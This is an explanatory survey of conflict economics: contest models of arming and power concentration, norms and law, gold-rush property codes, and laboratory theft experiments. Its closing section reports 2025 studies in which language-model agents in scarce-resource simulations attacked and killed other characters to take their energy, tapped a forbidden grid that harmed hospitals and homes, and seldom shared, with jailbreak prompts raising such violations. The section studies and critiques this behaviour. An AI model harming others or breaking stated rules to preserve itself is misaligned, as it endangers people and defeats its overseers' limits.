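Winning can also give a faction an advantage in the next conflict. If it captures the government, for example, it gains the use of the army and police. Mehlum and Moene (2006), in *Fighting Against the Odds*, found that such an advantage reverses the conclusions of one-period models. The larger the incumbent's advantage, the more there is to gain from winning now, because the victory may also decide the next contest.

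Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, studied where this kind of competition leads when there are many contestants. The society in this model consists of N family lines. In each generation, a person inherits a stock of power, which wears away at a constant rate unless its owner adds to it. Power can mean weapons, lobbying capacity or political connections. Building it quickly is disproportionately expensive. The members of each generation then compete for a prize of fixed size, which we can set at 1. Papazyan used Hirshleifer's difference form, so that a person with power x_i wins with probability

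p_i = exp(λx_i) / Σ_j exp(λx_j)

where the sum runs over everyone and λ does the same work as k did with two contestants. Nobody in the model produces anything or forms an alliance, and people care only about the contest in their own lifetime.

An extra unit of power is worth λp(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half, so two closely matched rivals drive each other to build more and more power. Someone far behind gains little from trying to catch up and lets their power decay. Papazyan proved that a society can settle into equality, dictatorship, or an oligarchy in which several families hold as much power as possible and the others have none. Which outcome it reaches depends on how power was distributed at the start.

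Powerful families cannot remain equal once there are too many of them. If N families are equally strong, each wins with probability 1/N, and another unit of power is worth λ(N − 1)/N² to each. Suppose λ is 4 and maintaining the last unit of power costs 0.5. That unit is worth 1 with two families and 0.56 with six, so they all maintain full power. With seven it is worth only 0.49, and equality at full strength is no longer stable.

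A dictatorship can survive in a society of any size if power is effective enough relative to the resources it takes. Each powerless person is too far behind the dictator to gain from making an effort, but the small chances that powerless people have under the difference form add up when there are many of them, and the dictator has to keep investing to stay ahead. Oligarchies can also survive in large societies, but only up to a certain number of oligarchs. Beyond that number, the oligarchs face the same problem among themselves as the seven families.

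Papazyan presents this as a mechanism for the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 claim that a few people end up holding power in any large group. The result also reverses part of an earlier finding by Acemoglu and Robinson. In their model, which has only two players (the state and civil society), competition between near equals keeps power in balance. Papazyan found that the same competition destroys the balance when there are enough competitors.

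The model does not support a conclusion as strong as that the present concentration of power in many countries will not correct itself. It assumes that the prize stays the same size while the population grows, so there is less to win per person. Papazyan shows in an extension that more equal arrangements can survive in large societies if the prize grows fast enough. In the example with λ at 4, the prize only needs to grow at the same rate as the number of families, because the value of another unit of power then no longer shrinks towards zero.

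If people care enough about the distant future, equality at full strength becomes the only stable outcome, because building up power takes a temporary sacrifice and brings a lasting benefit. Papazyan considers this case uninformative. It seems odd to set it aside, though, because the model is meant to describe families and parties that plan for generations, among others. Equality among the strong breaks down in large societies, but by Papazyan's own stability conditions, a large society in which nobody has any power can stay that way if acquiring the first unit takes a large enough sacrifice.

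Papazyan has not yet fitted the model to data. The model also leaves out alliances, the most obvious remedy for the weak, which Hobbes thought could bring down even the strongest person. A thousand people who each have a negligible chance against a dictator might do much better as one army, if they could agree on how to divide what they won.

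## Norms and law as ways to divide goods without arming

People who agree in advance how to divide a good have less reason to arm over it. They may rely on law, enforced by courts and police, or on a norm that they keep without such enforcement. In *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming*, Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas (2012) include both in one model to see how much arming each can prevent.

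### What a norm does in the model

Two villages have a joint income of Y. Law protects a share σ of it, the secure share, and the villages can contest the rest. Each village first decides how much to spend on arms. They then see each other's arms and decide whether to fight or settle, and a fight follows if either of them wants one. The winner of a fight takes all the contested goods, but only a share φ of them survives. If the villages settle, the goods stay intact, and A's share of them is

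β × g_a / (g_a + g_b) + (1 − β) × ½

Here β is the division norm. When β is 1, the villages divide the goods in proportion to their arms, and when β is 0, each gets half regardless of its arms. A norm in this sense determines how much a village can gain by bringing more rifles to the negotiations, but it does not forbid anyone to arm.

If both villages have g units of arms, one more unit raises A's share by β/(4g). The extra share is worth β(1 − σ)Y/(4g) and the unit costs 1, so each village arms until

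g = β(1 − σ)Y / 4

The table shows what this means when Y is 100, nothing is secure and 80 percent of the goods would survive a fight.

| What the villages do | Arms, each | Income after paying for arms, each |
|---|---|---|
| Settle, β = 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Settle, β = 0.8 | 20 | 30 |
| Settle, β = 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Fight | 20 | 20 |

Standard bargaining theories predict that β will equal φ, which is 0.8 here. Each village then gets what it could expect to win in a fight, plus half of the 20 that the fight would have destroyed. Villages that settle strictly by strength buy more arms than villages that fight, because a settlement leaves 100 to divide and a fight leaves only 80. Two pairs of countries can therefore be equally peaceful but have very different military budgets.

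Law reduces the other term in the formula, the amount of income open to contest. If courts secure half of all income, arming falls by half at any given β. With β at 1, each village spends 12.5 on arms. If the villages own equal shares of the secure half, each has 37.5 left after arming.

### When equal sharing fails

With β at 0, both villages are unarmed, and under the ratio form one rifle is enough to win everything. If 80 percent of the goods survive a fight, a village that breaks the norm gets almost 80 instead of 50. If only 40 percent survive, it gets 40 and is better off keeping the norm. Equal sharing therefore breaks down when φ, the share that survives, is above ½, because a village then gains by attacking its unarmed partner.

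The villages can still settle if the norm gives some weight to arms, so that neither is defenceless. Garfinkel and colleagues show that when φ is above ½, a settlement can last only if

β ≥ 1 − 2√(φ(1 − φ))

For φ = 0.8, the lowest workable β is 0.2. Each village then has 5 units of arms and an income of 45. A village planning an attack would do best to buy 15 units. It would win three times in four, for an average of 60, and have 45 left after paying for the arms, the same as it gets by settling. With β at 0.1, a village would get about 54 by attacking and 47.5 by settling, so the norm fails.

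The less destructive fighting is, the more arms it takes to keep the peace. The lowest β that keeps the peace is 0.4 when 90 percent of the goods survive a fight, and about 0.8 when 99 percent do. The secure share σ doesn't affect this threshold, because a village keeps its secure income whether it fights or settles. Law reduces what the villages spend on arms and what they can lose in a fight, but in this model it doesn't make a peaceful settlement easier to sustain.

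This result depends partly on the ratio form. Hirshleifer's difference form gives an unarmed village some chance of winning. Under that form, when φ is 0.8 and k is 0.04, an attacker could expect no more than 40 from an unarmed partner, and equal sharing would survive.

A norm that always gave A 70 and B 30 would also make arms useless, but B would attack whenever more than 30 percent of the goods would survive the fight. Between equally strong parties, the most stable rule that ignores arms is therefore an equal split. That may be one reason equal shares are common, apart from any sense of fairness.

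Fighting remains an equilibrium even when a settlement is possible. A village that expects an attack cannot prevent it by offering to settle, so it might as well prepare to fight. The norm works only if each side expects the other to keep it. The model takes β as given and does not explain where these expectations come from.

### How a rule can hold without an enforcer

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price suggested one answer in 1973, while trying to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. In their game, now called hawk–dove, two animals want the same prize. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. If the prize adds 40 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 100, the average payoffs are as follows.

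| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −30 | 40 |
| Dove | 0 | 20 |

A population of doves would average 20, but a single hawk among them would get 40 every time, so hawks would spread. A population of hawks would average −30, but a single dove among them would get 0, so doves would spread. The mixture settles at 40 percent hawks, where both types average 12.

Now suppose everyone follows the rule "the possessor keeps it", fighting like a hawk for whatever they already hold and giving way to anyone who got there first. If each is the possessor half the time, the average payoff is 20, as in the population of doves, but this arrangement is stable. An intruder who breaks the rule faces a possessor who will fight, and averages −30 instead of 0. A possessor who offers to share gets 20 instead of 40. Nobody has to punish offenders, because breaking the rule already lowers their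 payoff.

The rule fails when the prize is worth more than the loss from injury. If the prize rises to 120, an intruder who fights averages (120 − 100)/2, or 10, which is better than walking away with nothing. The rule also requires the two sides to be about equally strong. With a nine-in-ten chance of winning, an intruder could expect to gain 26 from a fight over the prize of 40. Hume, too, made rough equality of power a condition of property. The rule also does little for someone who is always the latecomer and so averages 0, although that is still better than fighting.

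The opposite rule, "the intruder gets it", is just as stable in the game, although goods would then change hands at every meeting. So the game shows why some rule may hold, but not why that rule should favor the possessor. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who must coordinate without talking often pick the option that stands out, which he called a focal point. Possession usually stands out because both sides can see who was there first.

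Repeated dealings can support a norm that would fail in a single meeting. Suppose the two villages split an income of 100 equally every year, a fight would leave 80 percent of it, and one attack would end the arrangement for good. Each village gets 50 a year under the norm. An attacker would get 80 this year, but the villages would then fight every year and average 20 each. An attack therefore gains 30 now and loses 30 in every later year, so the villages will keep the norm if they value a unit of income next year at least half as much as one today. Skaperdas and Vaidya expect such norms to work best in small societies, whose members can punish one another over time. The loser of a fight must also still be able to punish the winner. Garfinkel and colleagues note that if the first victory leaves the winner stronger in all later disputes, the prospect of a long future can make settlement less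 likely.

### When it pays to create owners

In 1967 Harold Demsetz argued that people create property rights when a resource becomes valuable enough to justify the trouble. His example was the Montagnais of Labrador, who began to assign rights over beaver after European traders raised the value of fur. Unowned hunting grounds attract too many hunters, and the gain from keeping some hunters out grows with the value of the furs.

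Umbeck (1977) objected in *The California Gold Rush* that this account leaves out the cost of creating rights. People have to meet, agree on who gets what and guard the result. This costs more when the resource is more valuable, because people have more to argue over and thieves have more to steal. Suppose a set of rights costs 30 plus half the value of the resource. Rights to a resource worth 50 would cost 55, so nobody would create them, but rights to one worth 100 would cost 80, so people would. Umbeck had to assume that the cost rises more slowly than the value. Where it doesn't, a more valuable resource may bring more fighting instead of rights, as oil did in Nigeria.

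Boyce and Bruner (2009), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, asked when people under anarchy will pay for something that protects everyone's property, such as a night watch. If they choose their rifles and their contributions to the watch at the same time, nobody contributes, because a rifle helps its owner both keep grain and take it, while the watch makes the neighbours' grain harder to take. People may contribute if they commit their contributions before they arm, because a stronger watch gives everyone less reason to buy rifles and each contributor then faces fewer of them. This also requires production to be valuable enough relative to the number of people, since each person in a large group is more tempted to let others pay. Property may not be fully secure even if people do contribute.

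A king who taxes everyone to pay for the watch can end conflict completely, even in some cases where voluntary contributions would fail. But a king strong enough to protect property can also take it. William the Conqueror sometimes took back land he had granted and sold it to a higher bidder.

The irrigation canals of medieval Valencia, one of the cases for which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom became known, show how a group can monitor its members with little effort. Farmers along a canal took water in turn. Each had good reason to watch the farmer before them, whose turn had to end before theirs could begin, and they could bring anyone who wasted water before a council of farmers. Watching took almost no extra effort because the next farmer was already waiting there. Ostrom also found successful arrangements for Swiss pastures and Japanese forests, and concluded that lasting ones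 have clear boundaries, including rules about who may use the resource.

A group may also need to split into smaller groups before it can agree. The Slaughter oil field in Texas lies under 71,000 acres that belonged to more than a hundred owners, and oil flows towards whoever pumps fastest. The owners failed to agree on a single plan for the field, but they formed 28 smaller units and drilled 427 wells along the borders to stop oil from crossing. Boyce and Bruner estimate that these wells cost less than 3 percent of what the field earned after drilling costs. However, Texas courts backed the contracts, so this is not a case of anarchy.

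In the 1980s, the legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed cattle ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, and found that they followed norms even where they could have gone to court. The law on damage by stray cattle differed from one part of the county to another, but neighbours held the owner of the cattle responsible everywhere, and many of them misunderstood the law. They kept rough mental accounts of favours and offences. They gossiped about a careless owner and, if that failed, threatened to harm the animals. Ellickson expected such norms to serve the common good only in close-knit groups, where people will meet again and hear about each other's conduct. The ranchers also lived under a state that would have punished a serious assault, so their norms did not have to prevent violence on their own.

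### The gold fields of California

The California gold rush is a better test of what people do without law. Less than three weeks after the discovery of gold in January 1848, Colonel Richard Mason, the American military governor, abolished the Mexican mining laws and put nothing in their place. He could not have enforced much anyway, because soldiers earned $7 a month and were deserting for the mines.

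Umbeck found no agreements from 1848 that gave individual miners their own land. Gold was plentiful at first, and the known fields grew within six months to more than 10,000 square miles. Nearly 10,000 people came to mine them that year, almost all with guns, but observers reported little violence. Anyone who found a stream crowded could move on. By the end of 1849, California had about 107,000 people, and miners were calling meetings to divide the ground into claims. At Jackass Gulch, for example, a claim could be at most 100 feet square. Miners lost their claims if they left them for five days without good reason while there was water to work them. A jury of five settled disputes.

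Umbeck argued that the threat of force, rather than an equal-shares norm, could explain these agreements. In nearly 200 such agreements, the miners had decided by majority vote. If miners are about equally good at fighting, the larger side would win a fight, so a vote gives the same result with less bloodshed. At one river bar, newcomers outnumbered the claim holders and voted to cut claims to 40 feet, which the holders had to accept.

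The division of the land cannot show whether Umbeck was right. In the model of Garfinkel and colleagues, two equally strong parties get equal shares whether β is 0 or 1, so equal claims could reflect a shared sense of fairness or an equal capacity for violence. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence of how miners treated weaker people.

Zerbe and Anderson (2001), in *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions*, argued that the miners relied on ideas of fairness from their own culture as focal points, such as equality, respect for property and reward in proportion to work. They also objected that Americans hardly fought each other over claims, as McDowell (2012) reports in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*. That objection seems weak, because in Umbeck's theory the miners agree precisely to avoid fighting. McDowell's own criticism is more damaging. Umbeck's theory, as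 McDowell describes it, predicts the size of claims by comparing the time a miner would spend fighting for more land with the time lost from digging. But a miner in a gunfight also risks his life, and nobody can measure that risk in hours.

McDowell was not convinced by the cultural explanation either. Americans back east also considered their property rules fair, yet those rules let owners leave land idle or buy as much as they could afford, which the miners' codes often did not. Miners elsewhere, who had probably never heard of the California codes, developed similar rules. In Brazil in the 1980s, claims were about five metres square for miners working by hand and ten metres square for those with motor pumps. Miners in Benin lost their shafts if they abandoned them. At Mount Kare in Papua New Guinea, miners worked in holes six to ten feet square. McDowell concluded that geology mattered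 more than culture, because surface gold attracts crowds that nobody can keep out, and a person with simple tools can work only a small patch. But researchers have studied very few of the hundreds of gold rushes of the past century, so the pattern may be less general than these cases suggest.

Scholars also dispute how secure the claims were. Umbeck pointed out that miners paid thousands of dollars for rich claims, which would make no sense if anyone could take them. In *Gold Rush Legacy*, Clay and Wright (2012) examined 52 codes written between 1850 and 1852. All of them limited the size of a claim, and 42 required the holder to work it, but only 24 had rules for resolving disputes. Miners usually got a claim by "jumping" one that its holder seemed to have abandoned, which the codes allowed. People without claims had a reason to stop early arrivals from keeping the best ground permanently,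 and they could vote at the meetings. Clay and Wright therefore see the codes as rules for an orderly turnover of sites in a race for a few rich deposits. They also report continual litigation over what counted as work.

Both accounts can be right, since a claim could be safe while someone was digging there and open to others once the digging stopped. This is close to the possession rule in the hawk–dove game, a connection that *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* also draws. The paper tests the economist Robert Sugden's theory that order can arise spontaneously where following a rule helps everyone avoid damaging confrontations. Eyewitness accounts suggest that miners respected claims because they expected the holders to defend their rights, not because they feared disapproval.

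The anthropologist David Cleary, who spent two years among miners in Brazil, also found that people very rarely took a working claim by force. Anyone who did would have had to deal with the holder's friends and relatives, and might then have found nobody willing to work for him or sell him supplies on credit. But boundary disputes were common, as one would expect if the rule depends on both sides seeing who was there first.

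### Who the rules protected

Americans in California mostly left each other's claims alone but used force to drive out miners of other ethnic groups. Eight of the 52 codes restricted foreigners, and in 1850 the state imposed a tax of $20 a month on foreign miners. The state also reimbursed miners for the cost of defending themselves against Native Americans. At Mount Kare, the two largest ethnic groups fought two battles with bows and arrows. They let highlanders from farther away dig only in abandoned holes and did not let white people dig at all.

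Relative strength seems to have mattered much more between groups than within them. This partly supports Umbeck, because those who lost their claims often could not muster a majority, but fairness may still have mattered among insiders. Shared language and kinship probably made it easier both to agree on a rule and to gather an armed crowd against outsiders. Experimenters have since looked for similar property norms in the laboratory, where they can control who is strong.

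Norms can also fail when each side follows a different one. *High Noon On the Western Range* attributes the Johnson County War of 1892, in which Wyoming's large cattle companies fought settlers, to a conflict between two systems of property rights. Two people who each believe they are the rightful possessor will both fight if they follow the possession rule.

Still, the American frontier as a whole may have been less violent than its reputation suggests. Joshua Robinson, an economist, and colleagues studied the Homestead Acts, under which the government assigned land but left settlers to guard it. They concluded that settlers who thought conflict was likely chose less valuable land, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham's *Research shows that conflict avoidance is how society overcomes violence*. More homestead claims led to more homicides, but the university quotes Robinson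 as calling the increase "economically insignificant". Avoiding conflict can still be wasteful if settlers leave good land unused because someone might fight them for it.

### What law adds

Law can protect people who would lose a fight, provided that somebody pays for it. Suppose β is 1, the villages' income is 100, and a court that costs 4 would make 10 percent of that income secure. Each village would save 2.5 on arms. Together they would save 5, more than the court costs, but neither would build it alone. According to Garfinkel and colleagues, this problem gets worse with more parties. It also gets worse with better norms, since villages that already share equally without arms gain nothing from a court. A society may therefore neglect its courts while its norms are working, and have little protection if those norms fail.

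Law and norms between states have developed together. French and German troops repeatedly confronted each other across their border in the four decades before the First World War, but today people cross it without checks. Garfinkel and colleagues credit this change to the organisations that grew from a joint coal and steel arrangement into the European Union, although American protection and a common Soviet threat may also have helped. They also think a norm against changing borders by force has reduced arming since 1945.

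Making land ownership secure is harder than writing a law. Skaperdas and Vaidya explain that a state also needs surveyors, a registry of titles, courts and police, and that everyone has to believe these are almost free of corruption. Colombia apparently had good laws, but insurgents, gangs and paramilitaries still drove more than 3 million rural people from their homes, in some cases to take their land.

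Where a norm already works, a law may change little. In 1866 Congress let miners acquire full legal title to their claims, but only four claims had gone through the process by 1867, and California's gold output hardly changed. Umbeck took this as evidence that the miners' own rights were already good enough. But conflicts over river mining were harder to settle than those over small surface claims. Companies that diverted whole rivers to reach the gold in the bed came into conflict with others upstream and downstream, and with miners on the banks. Far more money was at stake, and McDowell reports that the parties did not settle these disputes themselves but ended up in court.

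## Experiments in which people or AI models can steal

In a laboratory, researchers can decide who is rich, who can talk to whom, whether participants will meet again and whether an outside authority punishes theft. Historians of gold rushes cannot control these conditions. In the experiments with people described here, participants could usually take goods from one another without outside punishment, and they generally earned real money from what they produced or took.

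### Pairs who produce and take

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the paradox of power, the idea that the poorer side fights harder and so narrows the gap. They ran 24 experiments with 279 people. Each person in a pair divided an endowment between production, which determined the pair's joint income, and fighting, which determined how they split it. Some people kept the same partner, and others got a new one every round. Their choices came much closer to the Nash equilibrium than to full cooperation. Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, report that people in these experiments produced less when the rules made taking more effective. They also report that under some of the rules, the partners' incomes ended up closer together than their endowments, as Hirshleifer had predicted.

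People cooperated somewhat more than they would in equilibrium, especially with a fixed partner and by the sixteenth round, which fits the idea that partners gradually learn to cooperate. They also did not overspend on fighting, although people usually do when the prize is fixed. *Peaceful Alternatives to Asymmetric Conflict* (Reddmann, 2024) suggests that people become less aggressive when they can produce something. If so, fixed-prize contests may exaggerate how much villages or countries would waste on fighting, since villages and countries always have other uses for their resources.

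In these pairs, the same effort served as both attack and defence. Carter and Anderton separated the two in 2001, in an experiment that Duffy and Kim describe. One person divided an endowment between production and defence, and another saw that choice before deciding how much to attack. People attacked more when the experimenters made attack more effective relative to defence.

Reddmann reviews a different game, in which an attacker who spends more than the defender takes everything the defender has left. Defenders usually spend more than attackers, and only about 30 percent of attacks succeed. Attackers still earn more, because they spend less and sometimes win. Reddmann then let defenders give attackers some of their money before the contest. Total spending on conflict fell, but paying was a bad deal for defenders, because in the rounds where they paid, they cut their own defence while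 attackers did not significantly reduce their attacks.

### Ten people and a government

Duffy and Kim studied larger groups and asked what difference a government would make. Ten students at the University of Pittsburgh played for 30 rounds. In each round, everyone chose to be a producer or a predator, though the instructions used neutral names for both. Predators spent all their time taking from producers. Producers chose how to divide their time between production and defence, and the average of their choices applied to all of them.

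Under the rules, a predator earned 3.4/D times as much as a producer, where D is the time producers spent on defence for each unit of time they spent on production. If producers spent 70 percent of their time on defence, D was 70/30, or 2.33, and a predator earned 46 percent more than a producer. At 80 percent, D was 4, and a predator earned 15 percent less. A single producer could not make predation less profitable than production by defending more, because only the average level of defence counted and predators chose without seeing it.

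In equilibrium, seven predators each earn $0.60 a round, and three producers each spend 70 percent of their time on defence and earn $0.41. A producer who became a predator would earn $0.38, because the group would have one more predator and one fewer producer to rob.

In three more sessions, an eleventh student, called the agent, set one level of defence for all producers and announced it before the others chose. The table compares the predictions with what people did in the last ten rounds.

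| | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Predators out of ten, predicted | 7 | 0 |
| Predators out of ten, observed | Slightly more than 7 | 0.57 |
| Time on defence, predicted | 70% | 80% |
| Time on defence, observed | 56% | 79% |

One of the three groups without an agent did especially badly. Its producers spent only 29 percent of their time on defence in the last ten rounds, and in two rounds all ten people chose to be predators, so there was nothing to take. Agents settled on 80 percent after about ten rounds. All three later tried 70 percent, hoping that the others would keep producing and everyone would earn more, with little success.

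The agent nearly eliminated theft, but most of the waste remained. With 80 percent of their time spent on defence, everyone earned $1.20 a round, whereas each would have earned $6 if all ten had produced full-time and nobody had stolen. The agent also helped less than the theory predicted. In equilibrium, each person would have earned about $21 over the whole session without an agent and $41 with one, including a $5 payment for turning up. The actual averages were $28.60 and $34.95. Groups without an agent did better than predicted because their producers neglected defence, which invited theft but left more time for production.

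The experiment also made government look safer than it is. Agents earned exactly what producers earned, so they had no reason to rob them, whereas a king might. Agents also imposed the same defence on all producers and let would-be predators see it in advance, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from authority and how much from visibility. In the earlier example of the wall, visibility alone was enough to stop an attack.

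### When people can talk

In *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma*, Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues (2016) put people in groups of five for 24 periods. In each period, everyone divided 10 tokens of effort between producing, stealing, guarding their own wealth and guarding the whole group's. Each token used to steal took 10 units from another member, unless the victim's protection stopped it. Each token put into production after the third earned less than 10 units, so a selfish person would put three tokens into production and seven into theft. If everyone did this, each would earn 39 units a period, compared with 70 if everyone only produced.

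Some groups could exchange typed messages before the first period and after every four periods. Theft fell by more than half, and people spent about 70 percent less on guarding their wealth, even though purely selfish players would ignore the messages, since anyone can promise not to steal and then steal. Talking helped more than a compulsory system of protection that similar groups could adopt in an earlier experiment.

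Fear of revenge does not seem to explain the improvement. In one version, participants could not see whether others had gained their wealth by producing or stealing, and the results were about the same. Groups that discussed punishing thieves did no better than the others. Groups stole less when more of their members agreed on a plan that did not mention punishment. However, the groups chose what to talk about, so honest people may have been more likely to make such plans.

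Many groups never reach an agreement not to steal. *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010) describes an experiment in which people could specialise, trade, and steal at no cost. In some cases, property emerged without outside enforcement when people organised themselves into groups, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded one another that everyone would benefit if nobody stole, and showed by their actions that they meant it. In *Property Species*, a recorded conversation, Bart Wilson recalled that only about one in six of the first sessions with theft had established rules about who owned what. There was a great deal of theft and poverty in the rest.

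Kimbrough and colleagues also gave some participants ways to protect their own goods. On average, this made things worse, perhaps because buying a lock shows the neighbours that the buyer doesn't trust them.

People sometimes solve the problem in ways the experimenters did not expect. *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* compared people with software agents that followed simple rules and had behaved like people when property was secure. When anyone could take anything, the agents no longer behaved like people. In five of six sessions, the human participants developed a convention of "mutual taking", in which they traded by taking goods from each other. Once this convention was available to the agents, they adopted it and again behaved like people. The agents had failed to predict the outcome because they were limited to arrangements their designer had thought of,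 and the simpler models of arming may have the same limitation.

*Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018) describes another experiment, in which people had plenty at different times and so could gain by helping each other through bad periods. Many started by trying to take from others, who could resist at a cost to both sides. Over time, participants shifted to giving voluntarily and returning favours, although the instructions had not suggested it.

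### A shared pool that either side can break up

Repeated dealings help people restrain themselves, but only if the relationship is likely to continue. *Can Violence Harm Cooperation?* (De Luca, Sekeris and Spengler, 2018) reports an experiment on this with 116 students at the University of York. Pairs of students drew points from a shared pool, and the points they left behind grew between rounds, like fish in a lake. A student could take a small amount, take a large amount or press a button labelled "chance". Pressing the button destroyed part of the pool and split the rest equally into a private stock for each student.

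Half of the students had a button that destroyed 60 percent of the pool, so pressing it was never worthwhile. They had a reason to take only small amounts, because a greedy player could expect the partner to be greedy from then on. The other students' button destroyed less, and pressing it became worthwhile once the pool had shrunk enough. In that case, both players know that someone will eventually break up the pool, so the threat of future greed has little force. Reasoning backwards from that point, neither has a reason to hold back in earlier rounds.

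Students with the cheaper button restrained themselves less, even in early rounds when few were likely to press it. They followed the path the theory predicts in only 24 percent of their games, and nobody with the expensive button followed it. Students who had been through a break-up were more likely to follow the theory in their next game.

Pressing the button in De Luca and colleagues' experiment is more like ending a partnership at a loss than like violent appropriation, which is how they interpret it. The person who presses it gets no more than the partner, and afterwards neither can rob the other. The experiment is good evidence that people conserve less when they expect a shared arrangement to collapse, but weaker evidence about what happens when one side can seize the whole pool.

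### Norms that people bring with them

Even when a laboratory experiment has no police, participants' behaviour may depend on the society they grew up in. *Security of Property as a Public Good* (2012) compared people in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States. Those from countries where people trusted each other more or felt safer were more likely to refrain from theft at the start and put more effort into production. Participants differed before they had any experience of the game, so they probably came with different expectations.

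Countries differ in many other ways, however. Fabbri and colleagues (2024) come closer to showing that institutions themselves change behaviour. They found that a land-rights reform reduced how much people took from others in a game, mainly among those whose own land was part of the reform and who could reach the courts more easily. Habits can also form within a single experiment. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, by Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, groups with a history of unenforced property rights later found it harder to specialise and trade over long distances.

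How much people steal also depends on how the owner got the good. Faillo and colleagues (2018), in *Thou shalt not steal*, asked some participants to bring their own belongings to the laboratory and had others work for their property. Without social enforcement, people showed little respect for property, but they still took less than a purely selfish person would. They took less from owners who had worked for their property. A model in which people care only about their own consumption cannot explain this difference, because a stolen good is worth the same to the thief however the owner got it.

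These results qualify the claim that insecure ownership makes people arm themselves. People often leave unguarded goods alone, particularly when they can talk to each other or think the owner deserves the goods. But the claim is about places where neither law nor custom restrains anyone, and everyone who takes part in an experiment has already learned some customs. Fabbri and colleagues also note that laboratory institutions are artificial and that sessions are too short to show long-term effects. An experiment of about an hour may mainly measure how long existing norms last once stealing becomes profitable.

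Scarcity can weaken such restraint. Reddmann describes an experiment by De Dreu and colleagues in which groups faced a risk that their members' endowments would be destroyed. This stress made the groups more aggressive towards other groups and more likely to try to take their resources. Letting members of a group talk to or punish each other may not help in such cases, because in other experiments Reddmann reviews, both made people contribute more to their own group's side of the fight, so the groups together wasted more.

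### Language models short of energy

In 2025, three research teams put language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, into simulated worlds with scarce resources. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the figures are best read as a record of how those older models behaved.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave eight models control of characters on a grid. They based the world on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food. They gave the models no goal, but told them that moving used 2 units of energy, that staying still used 1, and that a character that ran out would die. Characters could share energy with others nearby, or attack and kill them to take their energy.

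In the harshest test, two characters started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The researchers then repeated the test with a sentence added to the prompt telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows how often the models attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared | Shared when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
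| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but their results suggest six observations in each condition, because every percentage is a multiple of one sixth and the reported spread in the amount of sharing also fits six. If so, GPT-4o attacked five times out of six without the extra sentence and once out of six with it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. The evidence is weaker still if the six observations come from two characters in each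 of three trials, because one character's attack can provoke the other's.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in a "game" because its attacks had come from a genuine survival instinct and not from strategic play. The effect of one extra sentence is weak evidence for this, since one could as easily have expected more attacks in a game, where killing a character harms nobody. The original prompt described a world in which characters die when they run out of energy and can kill others to get more. GPT-4o may have been continuing a familiar kind of survival story until the extra sentence changed the genre.

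A second test also casts doubt on a general survival instinct. The researchers told the models to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned them that entering it would soon kill them. GPT-4o complied only a third of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, although it had attacked in half of the trials without food. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 also complied every time and had never attacked, which makes them clear exceptions to Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive.

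The trials without food cannot isolate the effect of scarcity, because no matching trials had plenty of food. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) varied the supply of power. In each of its 570 runs, four characters controlled by the same model had to survive for 13 turns, using one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden power grid, which gave 10 units at a time. The prompt warned that the grid supplied hospitals and homes and that using it would harm people. When power was scarce, all four could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery. In the other two conditions, they started with enough power to survive without taking any.

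Five of the eleven models changed their behaviour significantly with the supply of power. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B tapped the grid 31.3 times per run when power was scarce and 19.7 times when it was abundant, so scarcity was only part of the reason it broke the rule. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever used the grid in any condition. Almost no model gave power to another character. About half of the characters that obeyed the rule died, although they could all have lived by sharing the battery fairly.

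Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Survival Games*, placed a robot controlled by a language model alongside two simulated humans, with three runs for each model. An automated system counted ethical violations, which included watching someone for a chance to get their food. The robot averaged 4.33 violations per run when DeepSeek-R1 controlled it and none when GPT-4o did. But scarcity had little to do with the characters' deaths. Everyone started with 15 units of food, and GPT-4o's robot died after two days with 12 units left. The simulated humans also died with food remaining. The test therefore measured poor planning as well as behaviour under pressure.

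GPT-4o was the most aggressive model in one of these studies and among the best behaved in another. The studies used different worlds, rules and measures, so a model's attack rate in one simulation is a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. Prompts also had large effects. Chen and colleagues found that cooperative instructions reduced unethical actions, while prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards increased them. Mohammadi and Yavari found that moral instructions lowered Qwen's use of the grid under scarcity from 31.3 to 20.8 times per run, and messages describing a feeling of guilt after each violation lowered it to 6.9.

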